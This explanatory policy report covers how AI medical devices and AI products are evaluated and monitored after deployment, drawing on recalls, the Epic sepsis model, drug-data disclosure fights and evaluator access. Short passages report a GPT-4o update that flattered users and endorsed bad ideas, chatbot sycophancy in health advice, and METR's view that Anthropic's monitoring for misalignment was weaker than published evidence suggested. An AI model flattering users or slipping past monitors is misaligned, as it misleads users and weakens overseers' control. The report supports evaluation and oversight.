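*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and found 182 recalls, affecting 60 devices. In the United States a recall need not remove a product from use, and for software it may just be a corrective update. The most common cause, in 109 recalls, was a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had gone on sale without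 a clinical trial.

Some AI devices give wrong results that are serious enough for the manufacturer to act on, and devices should be monitored most closely in their first year. The absence of a recall doesn't show that the other 890 devices were accurate, because a manufacturer recalls a product only after someone finds a fault, and perhaps nobody was checking many of these devices for faults.

There are several reasons why a wrong output seldom becomes a report:

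- The user may never learn that it was wrong. A patient whose tumour the software missed may turn up two years later at a different hospital.
- A doctor usually signs off the result, so colleagues treat the mistake as the doctor's.
- Some errors are expected. If a manufacturer states that its tool finds 90 per cent of tumours, a missed tumour is not obviously a malfunction.
- Dismissing a false alarm takes seconds and reporting it takes much longer, though thousands of false alarms waste a lot of time and teach staff to ignore the tool.

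Better reporting forms would fix only some of this, because a doctor can't report an error that only a comparison of many cases would reveal. AI therefore needs active measurement as well.

### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system, missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in an outside check. It shows how long a weakness can last when nobody measures performance. The model came with Epic's electronic health record software. Epic had not put it through FDA review, so hospitals could switch it on without waiting for clearance.

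Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital tested Epic's sepsis model independently. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the scores the model had calculated for past patients with records of who developed sepsis. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documentation. The model would have raised an alert for 18 per cent of all patients. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly.

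Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the alerts to the hospital, as Epic advised customers to do. Tuning changes how many alerts staff see, but a different threshold would not have raised the score of 0.63, which summarises performance across all thresholds.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study of about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan, suggested one reason for the model's weakness. When predictions from the whole stay were counted, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 62 per cent for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have picked up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which makes it much less useful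 as a warning.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. That September, the FDA published guidance that treated software raising sepsis alarms as a medical device. From 2025, a federal rule required vendors of certified health records to show users how they had developed and tested such predictive tools, but within the year the government proposed dropping this requirement.

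Epic's fix makes shared evaluation harder, because if every hospital trains its own version of the sepsis model, a study at Michigan is weak evidence of how a version in Ohio performs. A shared evaluator could still supply a test for each hospital to run on its own records, with common definitions of sepsis and of a useful warning.

### Updates agreed in advance

If regulators require new clearance for every significant change to software, patients wait for better versions, but if they never require it, the original clearance soon means little. A predetermined change control plan is a compromise in which the regulator approves a set of future changes, and the tests they must pass, along with the product. The US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to accept such plans in 2022, and the agency published final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024.

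The plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of a hypothetical scan reader plans to retrain it twice a year on images from new models of scanner. The protocol requires each new version to find at least 90 per cent of tumours in a reserved set of scans and to raise false alarms on no more than 8 per cent of healthy ones. Only a version that meets both thresholds can go to hospitals without new clearance. The maker must apply again if it wants the software to clear scans without a radiologist, because the plan doesn't cover that use.

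If the plan's pass mark allowed each version to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate from 90 to 80 per cent without breaking a rule. Comparing every version with the original avoids this. Repeated testing on the same scans also raises the risk that an inadequate version passes by luck. If each such version has a 5 per cent chance of passing and the vendor tries 20 independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. An outside body could reduce this risk by holding the test scans itself and limiting the number of attempts, but under these plans the vendor normally runs the tests.

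Europe is moving in the same direction. RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR* reports that under the December 2025 proposal, a manufacturer and its certification body could agree on such a plan, and the manufacturer could then make the changes it covers without prior notice. In Britain, the MHRA has explored the idea in AI Airlock, a programme where it works through regulatory problems with vendors. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) describes a second phase, from April 2025 to March 2026, with seven technologies chosen from 51 applicants.

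### Evaluation over a product's life

Change control plans deal with updates one at a time. Kanakapura Sriranga and colleagues want to replace the single HTA verdict with evaluation at five stages:

1. preclinical work;
2. experimental use or "shadow mode", which NICE calls "silent mode";
3. early clinical use;
4. comparison with existing care;
5. surveillance.

The new framework adapts its stages from IDEAL, a framework for evaluating new surgical procedures, which also change as surgeons learn to do them. Classical HTA concentrates on the fourth stage. In the new framework, an assessor at an earlier stage asks only for the evidence that could exist by then and records what is missing.

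The evidence required also depends on the product's purpose, its risk class under EU law, and features such as whether it contains AI, acts autonomously or works remotely. The team has turned all this into rules that produce guidance from a few facts about a product. A shared evaluator of AI could use similar rules to explain why it requires more evidence for one product than for another.

There is no evidence yet that the framework leads to better decisions. The team finished a structured survey of expert opinion in April 2026 but has not yet published the detailed results, and pilot studies are under way. The team also acknowledges that payers and manufacturers need a way to fund evidence at every stage. The studies for all five stages could easily go unfunded.

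### Britain's National Commission

The British government has accepted the principle of continuous evaluation, at least for health. In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which published 44 recommendations a year later. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the main ones. New AI models would first get a restricted authorisation, and would have to perform safely under supervision before getting a fuller one. Monitoring would continue throughout a device's working life. The public could look up a device's safety record, including any incidents.

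According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission also wants the MHRA to authorise some changes in advance, and wants more regular reports on how AI devices perform. Manufacturers would get a process for reporting a decline in performance, even if no incident has occurred. The Commission would also improve the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report problems, and introduce fines for manufacturers that break the law. It criticised letting makers of AI software put their own products in Class I, when some may need more oversight.

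HTN also reports that 73 per cent of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence thought the current framework was insufficient to ensure safety and performance, and that 65 per cent wanted more done on post-market surveillance. These figures come from 761 responses and may overstate dissatisfaction, because people who are content with a system have less reason to respond.

On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations, as the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records. The response sets out initial next steps, but acceptance does not put the recommendations into force. On the same day, the MHRA opened applications for a third phase of AI Airlock. This phase will focus on post-market surveillance, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations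 published* (2026).

The main practical doubt is whether hospitals can do the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale needed. In the NHS award, some hospitals struggled to support even one evaluation. The Commission wants contracts to divide the work between vendor and hospital so that frontline staff don't do all of it.

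### What a finding about an old version is worth

NICE's early use route is supposed to take about six months, and companies then usually have three years to gather evidence, so the whole process can take three and a half years, which is a long time in AI. An evaluator that began it in June 2023 with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would finish in December 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 that November and GPT-5.2 that December. A vendor that replaced its model every four months would do so ten times in three and a half years.

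Each update to a deployed model could change the original finding. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the finding has a 90 per cent chance of still holding after ten updates. At 5 per cent per update, that falls to 60 per cent, and at 10 per cent, to 35 per cent. Nobody knows the real chance per update for a given use. An update that improves a model on average can still make it worse at one task, so a higher benchmark score doesn't show that the finding still holds.

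Some findings stay valid longer than others. For the invented AI assistant that drafts letters to housing applicants, the councils' record of how long letters took before the assistant was introduced doesn't depend on the model. Evidence on how carefully officers check drafts may stay valid through several updates, though officers may check less as the drafts improve. The share of drafts that are right goes out of date soonest, but it is also the cheapest to measure again.

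Retesting only that share would preserve most of the saving from pooling. In the earlier example, repeating the £600,000 shared evaluation after each of two updates eliminated the saving. If the evaluator instead reran a fixed accuracy test for £30,000 each time, the total would be £660,000 and the 40 councils would still save £1.14 million.

### Changes that nobody announces

Evaluators can retest a model after an update only if they know about the update. Vendors often sell a model under a general name that refers to whichever version is current. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy on questions about whether a number was prime fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Critics pointed out that the later version had mostly changed its usual answer and had not necessarily lost an ability. The distinction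 matters to researchers, but a customer whose software relied on the answers would have had the same problem either way.

Developers sometimes change a deployed model without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said that some of its testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the formal tests looked good and none of them measured flattery.

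A model can also get worse without any update. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic explained that faults in its computing systems had degraded some of Claude's answers in August and early September that year. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16 per cent of requests to one model. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting. User complaints are therefore still useful for surveillance. A version number is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the product still behaves as it did when tested.

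For the housing assistant, the evaluator could agree on triggers like these in advance:

| What happens | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model | Reruns the standard test letters and adds some new ones |
| The software company changes the assistant's instructions or sources | Does the same |
| Housing law changes | Rewrites the affected test letters, then retests |
| Officers start rewriting more than 38 per cent of drafts | Looks for the cause and reconsiders whether the assistant pays for itself |
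| Audits find more wrong letters reaching applicants | Warns all councils and advises a pause if the errors are serious |
| The assistant starts sending letters without an officer's check | Runs a new comparative study |
| Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Reruns a short test every month |

The monthly test is meant to detect unannounced changes. Some of its letters should stay secret, and some should be new each time, so that a vendor can't tune the assistant to them.

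### Notice and version numbers

Buyers can get notice of changes through their contracts. The 40 councils could require the vendor to identify the exact model version behind each draft, announce replacements in advance and keep the old version running long enough for a comparison. Many large developers already let business customers choose a dated version, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. But the councils buy from a software company, which would have to pass the notice on and disclose its own changes.

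American federal agencies already have related duties. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, explain that the White House budget office requires agencies to monitor high-impact AI after they deploy it, including for changes in how it works. Agencies must also make sure that their contracts leave them free to test. Other buyers need to read the small print. Ho and colleagues describe a law school whose proposed licence for an AI product banned any "test or review" of it. The vendor dropped the clause when the school negotiated, which suggests that some buyers could get better terms just by asking. (Researchers' access to live products is a separate problem.)

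### Incident reporting for general AI

Laws on AI incidents now exist, but they mostly concern disasters. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The Act also requires incident reports for high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits, but the EU has moved to postpone the rules for these systems. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A similar law in New York, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

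None of these laws would cover a run of wrong housing letters in England. California's definition covers events such as loss of control over a model resulting in death or injury. The reports also go to governments, and California will publish only anonymised summaries, so a buyer can't look up the record of a product it is considering.

A pooled body could collect reports of ordinary failures itself. It would need a short form that records the product, the version, the task, what went wrong and whether anyone caught it in time. The British definition of a device incident would adapt well to cover cases where the assistant gave a wrong answer, an officer relied on it, and it harmed an applicant or could have done. Near misses are worth counting because they are more common than actual harm and show how much depends on the officer's check.

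Relying on officers to report bad drafts would lead to the same under-reporting that the FDA has. An officer who corrects a bad draft in two minutes won't spend ten on a form. The software could instead record corrections automatically, which would also show how many drafts there were.

### Pooling usage data

Pooling may help most with active surveillance, because a single buyer often has too few cases to notice a change. Suppose each council checks 25 randomly chosen letters a month, and normally 2 per cent of the letters that reach applicants are wrong. One council would find a wrong letter about every two months. If the error rate doubled, it would find about one a month, which could easily be bad luck.

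Together, the 40 councils check 1,000 letters a month and normally find about 20 wrong ones, or about 40 if the error rate doubles. If they investigated whenever they found 31 or more, they would have a false alarm in just over 1 per cent of months and would detect a doubling in the first month about 94 per cent of the time. A council working alone would need more than three years to check as many letters.

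This works only if the councils count in the same way. They would need a shared definition of a wrong letter, and would occasionally have to exchange samples to check that they apply it equally strictly. They would also have to record which version of the model produced each letter, because averaging a new model's results with the old one's could hide a new fault. Totals could also hide a problem that affects one group of applicants or one council, so the evaluator should break them down where there are enough letters. The councils could share the counts but keep the letters, which contain applicants' private details.

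### What needs legal powers

A pooled body could start much of this now. It could run monthly tests through ordinary paid access, if the vendor's terms allowed it, and publish each result with the date and version. It could collect audit figures and incident reports from councils that agreed to share them. It could also write standard contract clauses on version numbers, notice and testing.

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so the evaluator would need legal powers to make a developer disclose a change to every affected buyer, hand over incident reports from other customers, or say how many people use a product and for what. Without powers like those of the EU's medical device authorities, an evaluator that found a dangerous fault could warn the councils and publish its evidence, but the vendor could go on selling the product to everyone else.

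Even with such powers, an evaluator may learn little if vendors do the measuring and nobody checks it. British device makers already have to gather data actively, yet most of their periodic reports never reach the MHRA. A law for AI should therefore require vendors to send their figures to the evaluator automatically, broken down by version, and let the evaluator audit how they were produced. This would add to vendors' costs, so the requirement could reasonably start with uses where a wrong answer can damage someone's health or cause them to lose their home or income.

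## Access to vendors' data

An evaluator can audit a vendor's figures only if it knows which figures exist. A vendor that runs ten tests and publishes the three best has not lied, but anyone who relies on those three will overrate the product. German assessors encountered this problem in 2009 with the antidepressant reboxetine, and they later measured how much the missing figures had distorted the evidence.

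### Reboxetine

Reboxetine went on sale in Germany and Britain in 1997, though the FDA refused to approve it in 2001. The G-BA later asked IQWiG to assess it. Eyding, Lelgemann and colleagues (2010), in *Reboxetine for acute treatment of major depression*, describe the agreement that IQWiG wanted the manufacturer, Pfizer, to sign. Pfizer would have to:

- list every trial of reboxetine it had sponsored, published or not;
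- supply full documents on whichever trials IQWiG selected;
- let IQWiG publish the relevant data.

The documents were mostly clinical study reports, the detailed trial records that companies give to regulators, which can run to thousands of pages. The list came first because without it Pfizer could choose which trials the assessors saw.

Pfizer sent a list of its published trials and the papers it had submitted to European regulators, but no complete list of its unpublished trials. IQWiG's staff found signs of unpublished trials in review articles and worked out that at least 16 trials had tested the drug, on about 4,600 patients. They had usable data on about 1,600. In June 2009 IQWiG complained publicly, in *Pfizer conceals study data*, that Pfizer had given no reason for refusing. In its preliminary report, IQWiG declined to judge the drug at all. *Finding studies on reboxetine* (Wieseler,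 McGauran and Kaiser, 2010) reports Pfizer's reply that it had supplied sufficient data. Pfizer then handed over most of the missing data.

Eyding and colleagues compared the results of the published trials with the results of all the trials. The 13 short-term trials included 4,098 patients, 74 per cent of whom were in trials whose main results were unpublished.

| Question | Published trials only | All trials (odds ratio, 95% confidence interval) |
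|---|---|---|
| Do more patients recover than on placebo? | Yes | No clear difference (1.17, 0.91 to 1.51) |
| Do as many recover as on SSRIs, the usual antidepressants? | No clear difference | Fewer recover (0.80, 0.67 to 0.96) |
| Do more have side effects than on placebo? | No clear difference | Yes (2.14, 1.59 to 2.88) |

The published trials roughly doubled reboxetine's apparent advantage over placebo. NICE had relied on them in its depression guideline when it judged the drug superior to placebo and as effective as other antidepressants. In September 2010 the G-BA decided that German insurers should stop paying for reboxetine.

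Most of Eyding's team worked or had worked for IQWiG, which campaigns for compulsory disclosure. A second analysis, a European review reported in MHRA's *Reboxetine* (2011), was more favourable to the drug. It included four older trials, mostly of hospital patients, that the German calculation had left out. Two of the four had lasted only four weeks. With all four included, 51 per cent of patients responded to reboxetine and 44 per cent to placebo, a statistically significant difference. The benefit appeared only in severe depression. The regulators concluded that the benefits still outweighed the risks.

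The MHRA acknowledged that the two sets of results were fairly similar. The dispute was about which trials to count and how much a small difference mattered, and outsiders could follow it because IQWiG had published the study reports on its website. The regulators had also compared the drug only with placebo, whereas SSRIs, the existing treatment, worked better and cost less than a third as much.

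### Tamiflu

The dispute over the flu drug Tamiflu took longer. The British government spent £424 million on stockpiling it between 2006 and 2013, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Lack of consensus over how well Tamiflu actually works* (2014). The business case assumed that antiviral drugs would cut complications and deaths by 40 to 50 per cent in a pandemic. Much of the confidence in Tamiflu came from a 2003 analysis of ten trials by its manufacturer, Roche. *Reporting bias in medical research* notes that only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

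*The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) describes how reviewers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, asked Roche for the data in 2009. Roche offered a confidentiality agreement that would have forbidden the reviewers to reveal that the agreement existed. It then promised full reports "within the coming days", sent parts of them, and later told the reviewers that they had all the detail they needed. The European regulator couldn't provide the rest. It lacked full reports on at least 15 trials, apparently because it had never asked for them.

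The reviewers got the full reports after what the Public Accounts Committee called a five-year delay, and found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by less than a day. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that a later Roche-funded analysis put the figure at about a day. The two sides could have agreed on that number years earlier, before the government had bought most of the stockpile.

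### Dossiers, penalties and registers

German assessors first tried voluntary disclosure. In 2005 IQWiG reached an agreement on data with the German drug industry association, and the industry's international bodies promised openness the same year. According to IQWiG, companies kept refusing its requests.

A German law has required disclosure for new drugs since January 2011, under a procedure described in G-BA's *The benefit assessment of medicinal products*. By the day a drug goes on sale, the company must submit a dossier that includes every trial it has carried out or commissioned. It may request a completeness check beforehand. The G-BA publishes an assessment within three months and decides three months later how much the drug adds to existing treatment. The company sets its own price for the first six months. After that, if the drug has a proven added benefit, the company can negotiate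 the price with the insurers. If it doesn't, a year's treatment must normally cost no more than the comparator.

A company that submits an incomplete dossier can still sell its drug and be paid for it, but at the price of a drug with no added benefit. In 2014, the G-BA held a hearing on Tybost, a medicine that boosts the effect of HIV drugs (G-BA, 2014). The company had left the part of the dossier on medical benefit blank, even after a request to complete it. The G-BA therefore treated the added benefit as unproven, and the company didn't contest this.

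The penalty in the European Union's joint assessments is blunter, as the assessors stop work. Walker reports the first two such cases, both in 2026, in *Two discontinued JCAs reveal emerging evidence standards*. The dossier for the cancer drug catequentinib didn't show transparently what evidence existed or justify the choice of studies. The one for Tacquell, a treatment for melanoma, lacked confidence intervals and other basic statistics. In both cases the assessors had asked twice for the missing information. A consultant Walker quotes contrasts these cases with the assessment of tovorafenib, which went ahead because its maker had documented the gaps in its evidence. The distinction is sensible, but stopping an assessment leaves national bodies without the report they were expecting.

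Trial registers help assessors find out when a trial is missing from a dossier, which the dossier alone can't show. A US law of 2007 requires companies to post the results of most drug trials, generally within a year of completion, and sets fines of up to $10,000 a day. Wieseler and colleagues point out that the law left out trials completed before September 2007 and drugs that the FDA never approved. Both exclusions would have applied to reboxetine. Germany's 2011 reform introduced a similar duty for drugs but not for devices, a gap that IQWiG (2010) criticised when the law was still a draft.

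Supplying all this is expensive. *AMNOG submission dossiers*, from the German drug industry association vfa, says the average dossier takes 12 months and costs €800,000, and criticizes assessors for ignoring much of what they demand. Drug companies have an interest in saying so, but an evaluator that imposed the German requirement on a small software company could easily drive it out of the market.

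### NICE's optional submissions

NICE has depended more on goodwill. In 2014 the Public Accounts Committee found that NICE had no legal power to demand data. NICE asked a company's UK medical director to confirm that the evidence was complete, but the director might not know about trials in other countries. The MHRA held fuller files and saw no legal obstacle to sharing them, but the two bodies didn't routinely share them.

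Companies don't have to supply anything for early use assessments of their devices and software. Lovell and colleagues say that company input improves the assessment, but that the short timetable makes it hard for companies to take part, especially the first time. Assessors may have to search company websites for studies. A company may also have renamed a product since a study appeared, and only the company is likely to know all the earlier names.

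When companies send data, they tell NICE which parts are confidential. NICE compiles these in a spreadsheet, and the external assessment group marks them in its report. The committee sees the marked figures, but readers of the public version see blacked-out text. At the time of the reboxetine case, IQWiG was stricter and didn't accept data that it couldn't publish. NICE's approach probably brings in more data, but outsiders can't fully check the resulting assessment.

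Redacting one figure also tends to require redacting others. The invented tool for reading heart scans gained 8 QALYs at £22,500 each, a net extra cost of £180,000. Suppose the vendor wants to keep its £150,000 licence fee secret. If NICE publishes the main result of £22,500 per QALY, the 8 QALYs, the £90,000 for extra drugs and the £60,000 saved in hospital care, anyone can work out the fee (£180,000 − £90,000 + £60,000 = £150,000). To keep the fee secret, NICE would also have to redact the main result or one of the other figures.

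### What an AI evaluator needs to see

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, divide the information into two kinds. Upstream information, such as training data and test records, is about how the developer built the model. Downstream information is about what happens when people use it. The organisations using the model hold much of this, and often nobody collects it. For the invented assistant that drafts housing letters, the main kinds of access would be:

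| Access | Who can give it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the product | Software company | How often drafts are wrong |
| Model internals, such as weights and intermediate calculations | Model developer | Possibly, why the model makes a certain mistake |
| Safeguards, with the option of switching them off | Both | Whether the model or a filter around it stops a bad draft |
| Test records | Both | Which tests the product failed, and on which version |
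| Usage logs | Software company | What officers actually ask the assistant to do |
| Deployers' data, such as corrections and complaints | Councils | Whether applicants got the right answer |

An evaluator could answer most of the councils' questions about housing letters using queries, test records and the councils' own data, without seeing the model's weights. Checking whether a model could help someone make a weapon would require much more access, including to a version without safeguards, because safeguards may fail.

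Deployers can also lack access to their own data. Kalkar and colleagues describe an audit of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside software company to extract data from the agency's own system. The agency couldn't give the state's auditors credible, complete and timely data, which delayed later audits. This is another reason for councils to secure a right to their own data before they sign a contract.

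Vendors' test records would fill a large gap in the published evidence. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 AI models. For 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so it could not be checked against another party's. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5 per cent threshold in about half the cases. Nearly all results (96.5 per cent) lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Nobody knows how many results the developers never published.

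Suppose the vendor tries the assistant in ten councils, and it gets 80 per cent of drafts right on average but 90 per cent in the best three. If the vendor publishes only those three trials, the error rate appears to be 10 per cent instead of 20. A buyer with a list of all ten trials, even without results, would know to ask about the other seven.

### Minimum conditions

In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions of access, independence and transparency for third-party evaluations. In practice, an evaluator should have enough access to answer its question, the developer shouldn't control the answer, and readers should be told the conditions under which the evaluator worked.

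A common minimum standard helps evaluators turn down bad terms. Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have restricted what evaluators may see and demanded very short turnaround times. An evaluator that objects alone may lose the work to one that accepts such terms. But the standard is voluntary, as the German industry's promises were in 2005, and a developer that dislikes it can decline the evaluation.

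### Testing health chatbots from outside

Researchers can test a public chatbot without asking anyone, but they may not learn much. Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Black Box*, tried to find out whether consumer chatbots give different health advice to different people, and whether they tell users what they want to hear. The team invented users who varied in location, browsing history, beliefs and social circumstances, and adapted questionnaires on attitudes to vaccination and reproduction into conversations. They met five barriers:

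- Question design. Factual questions got steady answers. Flattery was more likely to emerge over a long conversation, for instance when a patient kept playing down chest pain.
- User profiles. Companies don't disclose whether location, cookies or past chats affect an answer, and the researchers couldn't always reset a session to a clean start. When answers differed, they couldn't tell why.
- Technical limits. Terms of service, usage caps and software that detects bots all restrict large-scale testing through a browser. Developers' interfaces for programmers are easier to test, but may lack the memory and personalisation that ordinary users get.
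- Criteria. An answer can be factually right and still reassure a patient too much. Human reviewers differ on this, and an AI judge may share the chatbot's taste for agreeable answers.
- Stability over time. Silent updates meant that nobody could reliably repeat a test.

The paper is short and reports the obstacles, not how the chatbots behaved, so it can't show that they mistreat anyone. Access would not remove every obstacle, because question design and criteria are hard methodological problems that a researcher inside the company would also face. The other three obstacles depend largely on what companies disclose and permit.

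The team asks companies to label versions and to say which kinds of user data can influence health answers, without revealing their algorithms. It also wants a safe harbour, a promise not to ban or sue researchers who follow agreed rules. Security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's software, faced similar legal risks before such promises became normal. A safe harbour would place little burden on vendors, and a shared evaluator could negotiate one for many researchers at once.

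### What METR saw

A review by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, shows what more access can change. Anthropic had claimed that as of July 2026 its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developer didn't intend. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

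Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version. Those examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The unpublished evidence on reboxetine was likewise less favorable than the published evidence.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, rather than doing so because they were unflattering, since details of what a monitoring system misses could help someone evade it. Whatever the motive, readers with only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much. They know this only because METR was free to say that the private evidence was less favorable.

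METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Pfizer's trial reports could settle much of the argument about reboxetine because researchers already knew how to run and interpret drug trials. No test for misalignment is as mature, so an evaluator might remain unsure even with complete access.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Vendors have good reason to keep some information secret. A rival could copy a training method or the instructions behind a product. A thief who got a model's weights could run it without safeguards. Usage logs contain private information. A housing application, for example, may mention an illness, a debt or a violent partner.

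Evaluators also have information to protect. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, the Canadian ministry that houses the country's AI safety institute, lists test questions about dangerous materials, methods of getting past safeguards, and test sets that might leak into the training data of later models. It still recommends openness by default. An evaluator that must withhold a dataset can instead describe how it built and checked the data.

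These reasons apply to particular items, but vendors sometimes extend them to others. Roche cited patient confidentiality and intellectual property when it refused to release full reports. Doshi and colleagues replied that a trial's protocol and analysis plan contain no patient data, and that Roche could have anonymised the rest. A vendor should have to say what harm would follow if this evaluator saw this document. Usually the harm would come from publication or a leak, so the vendor should ask for precautions instead of refusing access.

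### Secure rooms and referees

A secure data room lets an evaluator read or analyse material but not copy it. This addresses most concerns about trade secrets and theft, provided that somebody also checks the evaluator's security. The vendor still chooses what to put in the room, so an evaluator should first get the list of tests, as IQWiG tried to do. Someone must also check what leaves the room, and if the vendor does this, it can remove unfavourable findings as well as trade secrets.

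An independent body should settle disputes over access. The EU's Digital Services Act already has such a system for very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 40, approved researchers can get internal data to study the risks these services pose to society if their request is necessary and proportionate. The request goes through a national regulator. The platform has 15 days to object, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must then propose an alternative, and the regulator decides, so the platform can't simply refuse, as Pfizer did at first.

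The Act wouldn't cover the housing assistant. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar system for AI evaluation in general, with an arbitration authority whose rulings would bind both vendors and evaluators. The evaluator would write down its question, methods and data needs before starting, so that a vendor could challenge an excessive request and the evaluator couldn't quietly change the question later. Several of them belong to organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, so they have an interest in a larger role for evaluators. The proposal is still good, but it needs a law to make it binding, since no vendor otherwise has to accept an arbitrator it hasn't agreed to.

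### Who reads what

Kalkar and colleagues also propose publishing results in tiers. In the housing example, it would work roughly like this:

| Reader | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The evaluated company and the body that supervises evaluators | The full report and record |
| Whoever rules on a dispute | The parts that concern it |
| Councils, software company and model developer | Findings on their own part, without one another's secrets |
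| Standards bodies and policymakers | Anonymous patterns across many evaluations |
| The public | What the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits |

This would let evaluators use confidential evidence, which IQWiG's all-or-nothing rule did not allow. But it would serve existing customers better than future ones. A forty-first council considering buying the assistant would count as part of the public and see only the least detailed report. The public tier of a pooled evaluation should therefore include error rates, the version tested and the test conditions, none of which reveals how the product works.

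METR's review suggests also requiring evaluators to state whether any evidence they leave out of the public tier made their conclusions more or less favourable. The councils could then learn, without seeing the private test records, that these were worse than the published ones.

### "Insufficient evidence" as a finding

Some vendors will still refuse to share their data. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should then be able to report that the evidence was insufficient, and explain what they couldn't assess and why. IQWiG did this for reboxetine in June 2009. If it had analysed the published trials instead, it would have told doctors that the drug worked, and Pfizer would have had no reason to send the unpublished ones.

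The effect of such a finding depends on how buyers respond to it. Suppose 40 councils would each pay £20,000 a year for the assistant, and that all of them buy it after a good report and none after a bad one. If half the councils still buy it after a finding of "insufficient evidence", a vendor that withholds its records earns £400,000 a year. Vendors that think a bad report is more likely than a good one will therefore keep their records private, and the evaluator will see only the better products.

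If the councils agree not to buy after such a finding, even a vendor with middling records does better by disclosing them than by withholding them. But the cost of complying must stay low. A dossier on the German scale would cost most of the £800,000 that the contract could bring in, and a vendor with a good product might withdraw. Evaluators also need to distinguish a vendor that refuses to share data from one whose data don't exist yet, because only the second may deserve a conditional contract.

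### Payment, and what could replace it

Companies comply with the German dossier duty because statutory insurers pay more for a drug with a proven benefit. IQWiG had no power to compel Pfizer in 2009, and it credits public pressure for the company's change of mind. But IQWiG's reports already guided the G-BA's decisions on what insurers would pay for, so Pfizer had money at stake as well as its reputation.

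For AI, the 40 councils could require vendors to supply test records as a condition of sale and treat a refusal as a failed evaluation. As with a conditional contract, this would put pressure on the software company but not on the large developer behind the model. The software company could pass on what it knows, and Article 53 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to give some information to companies that build on them, with protection for trade secrets. An evaluator needs a similar right to information, which only legislation can provide.

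A register of evaluations would depend less on who pays. A vendor would register each test it meant to cite to buyers before running it, and report the result afterwards. If it registered ten tests and reported three, it would have to explain the other seven. Registering every test would be pointless, because developers test constantly while building a model. Public buyers could instead refuse to accept scores from unregistered tests, which would not require new legislation.

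## Who pays for and appoints the evaluator

Giving an evaluator every test record doesn't make the evaluation independent, because a vendor that picks and pays the evaluator can still get a flattering report.

### Vendor, payer and government

Parties other than the vendor may also want a particular answer. A payer saves money when an evaluator rejects an expensive product, but once it has bought the product, it may prefer a good report to admitting it wasted the money. A government may want an industry to grow, a trade deal to succeed or its own AI programme to look successful.

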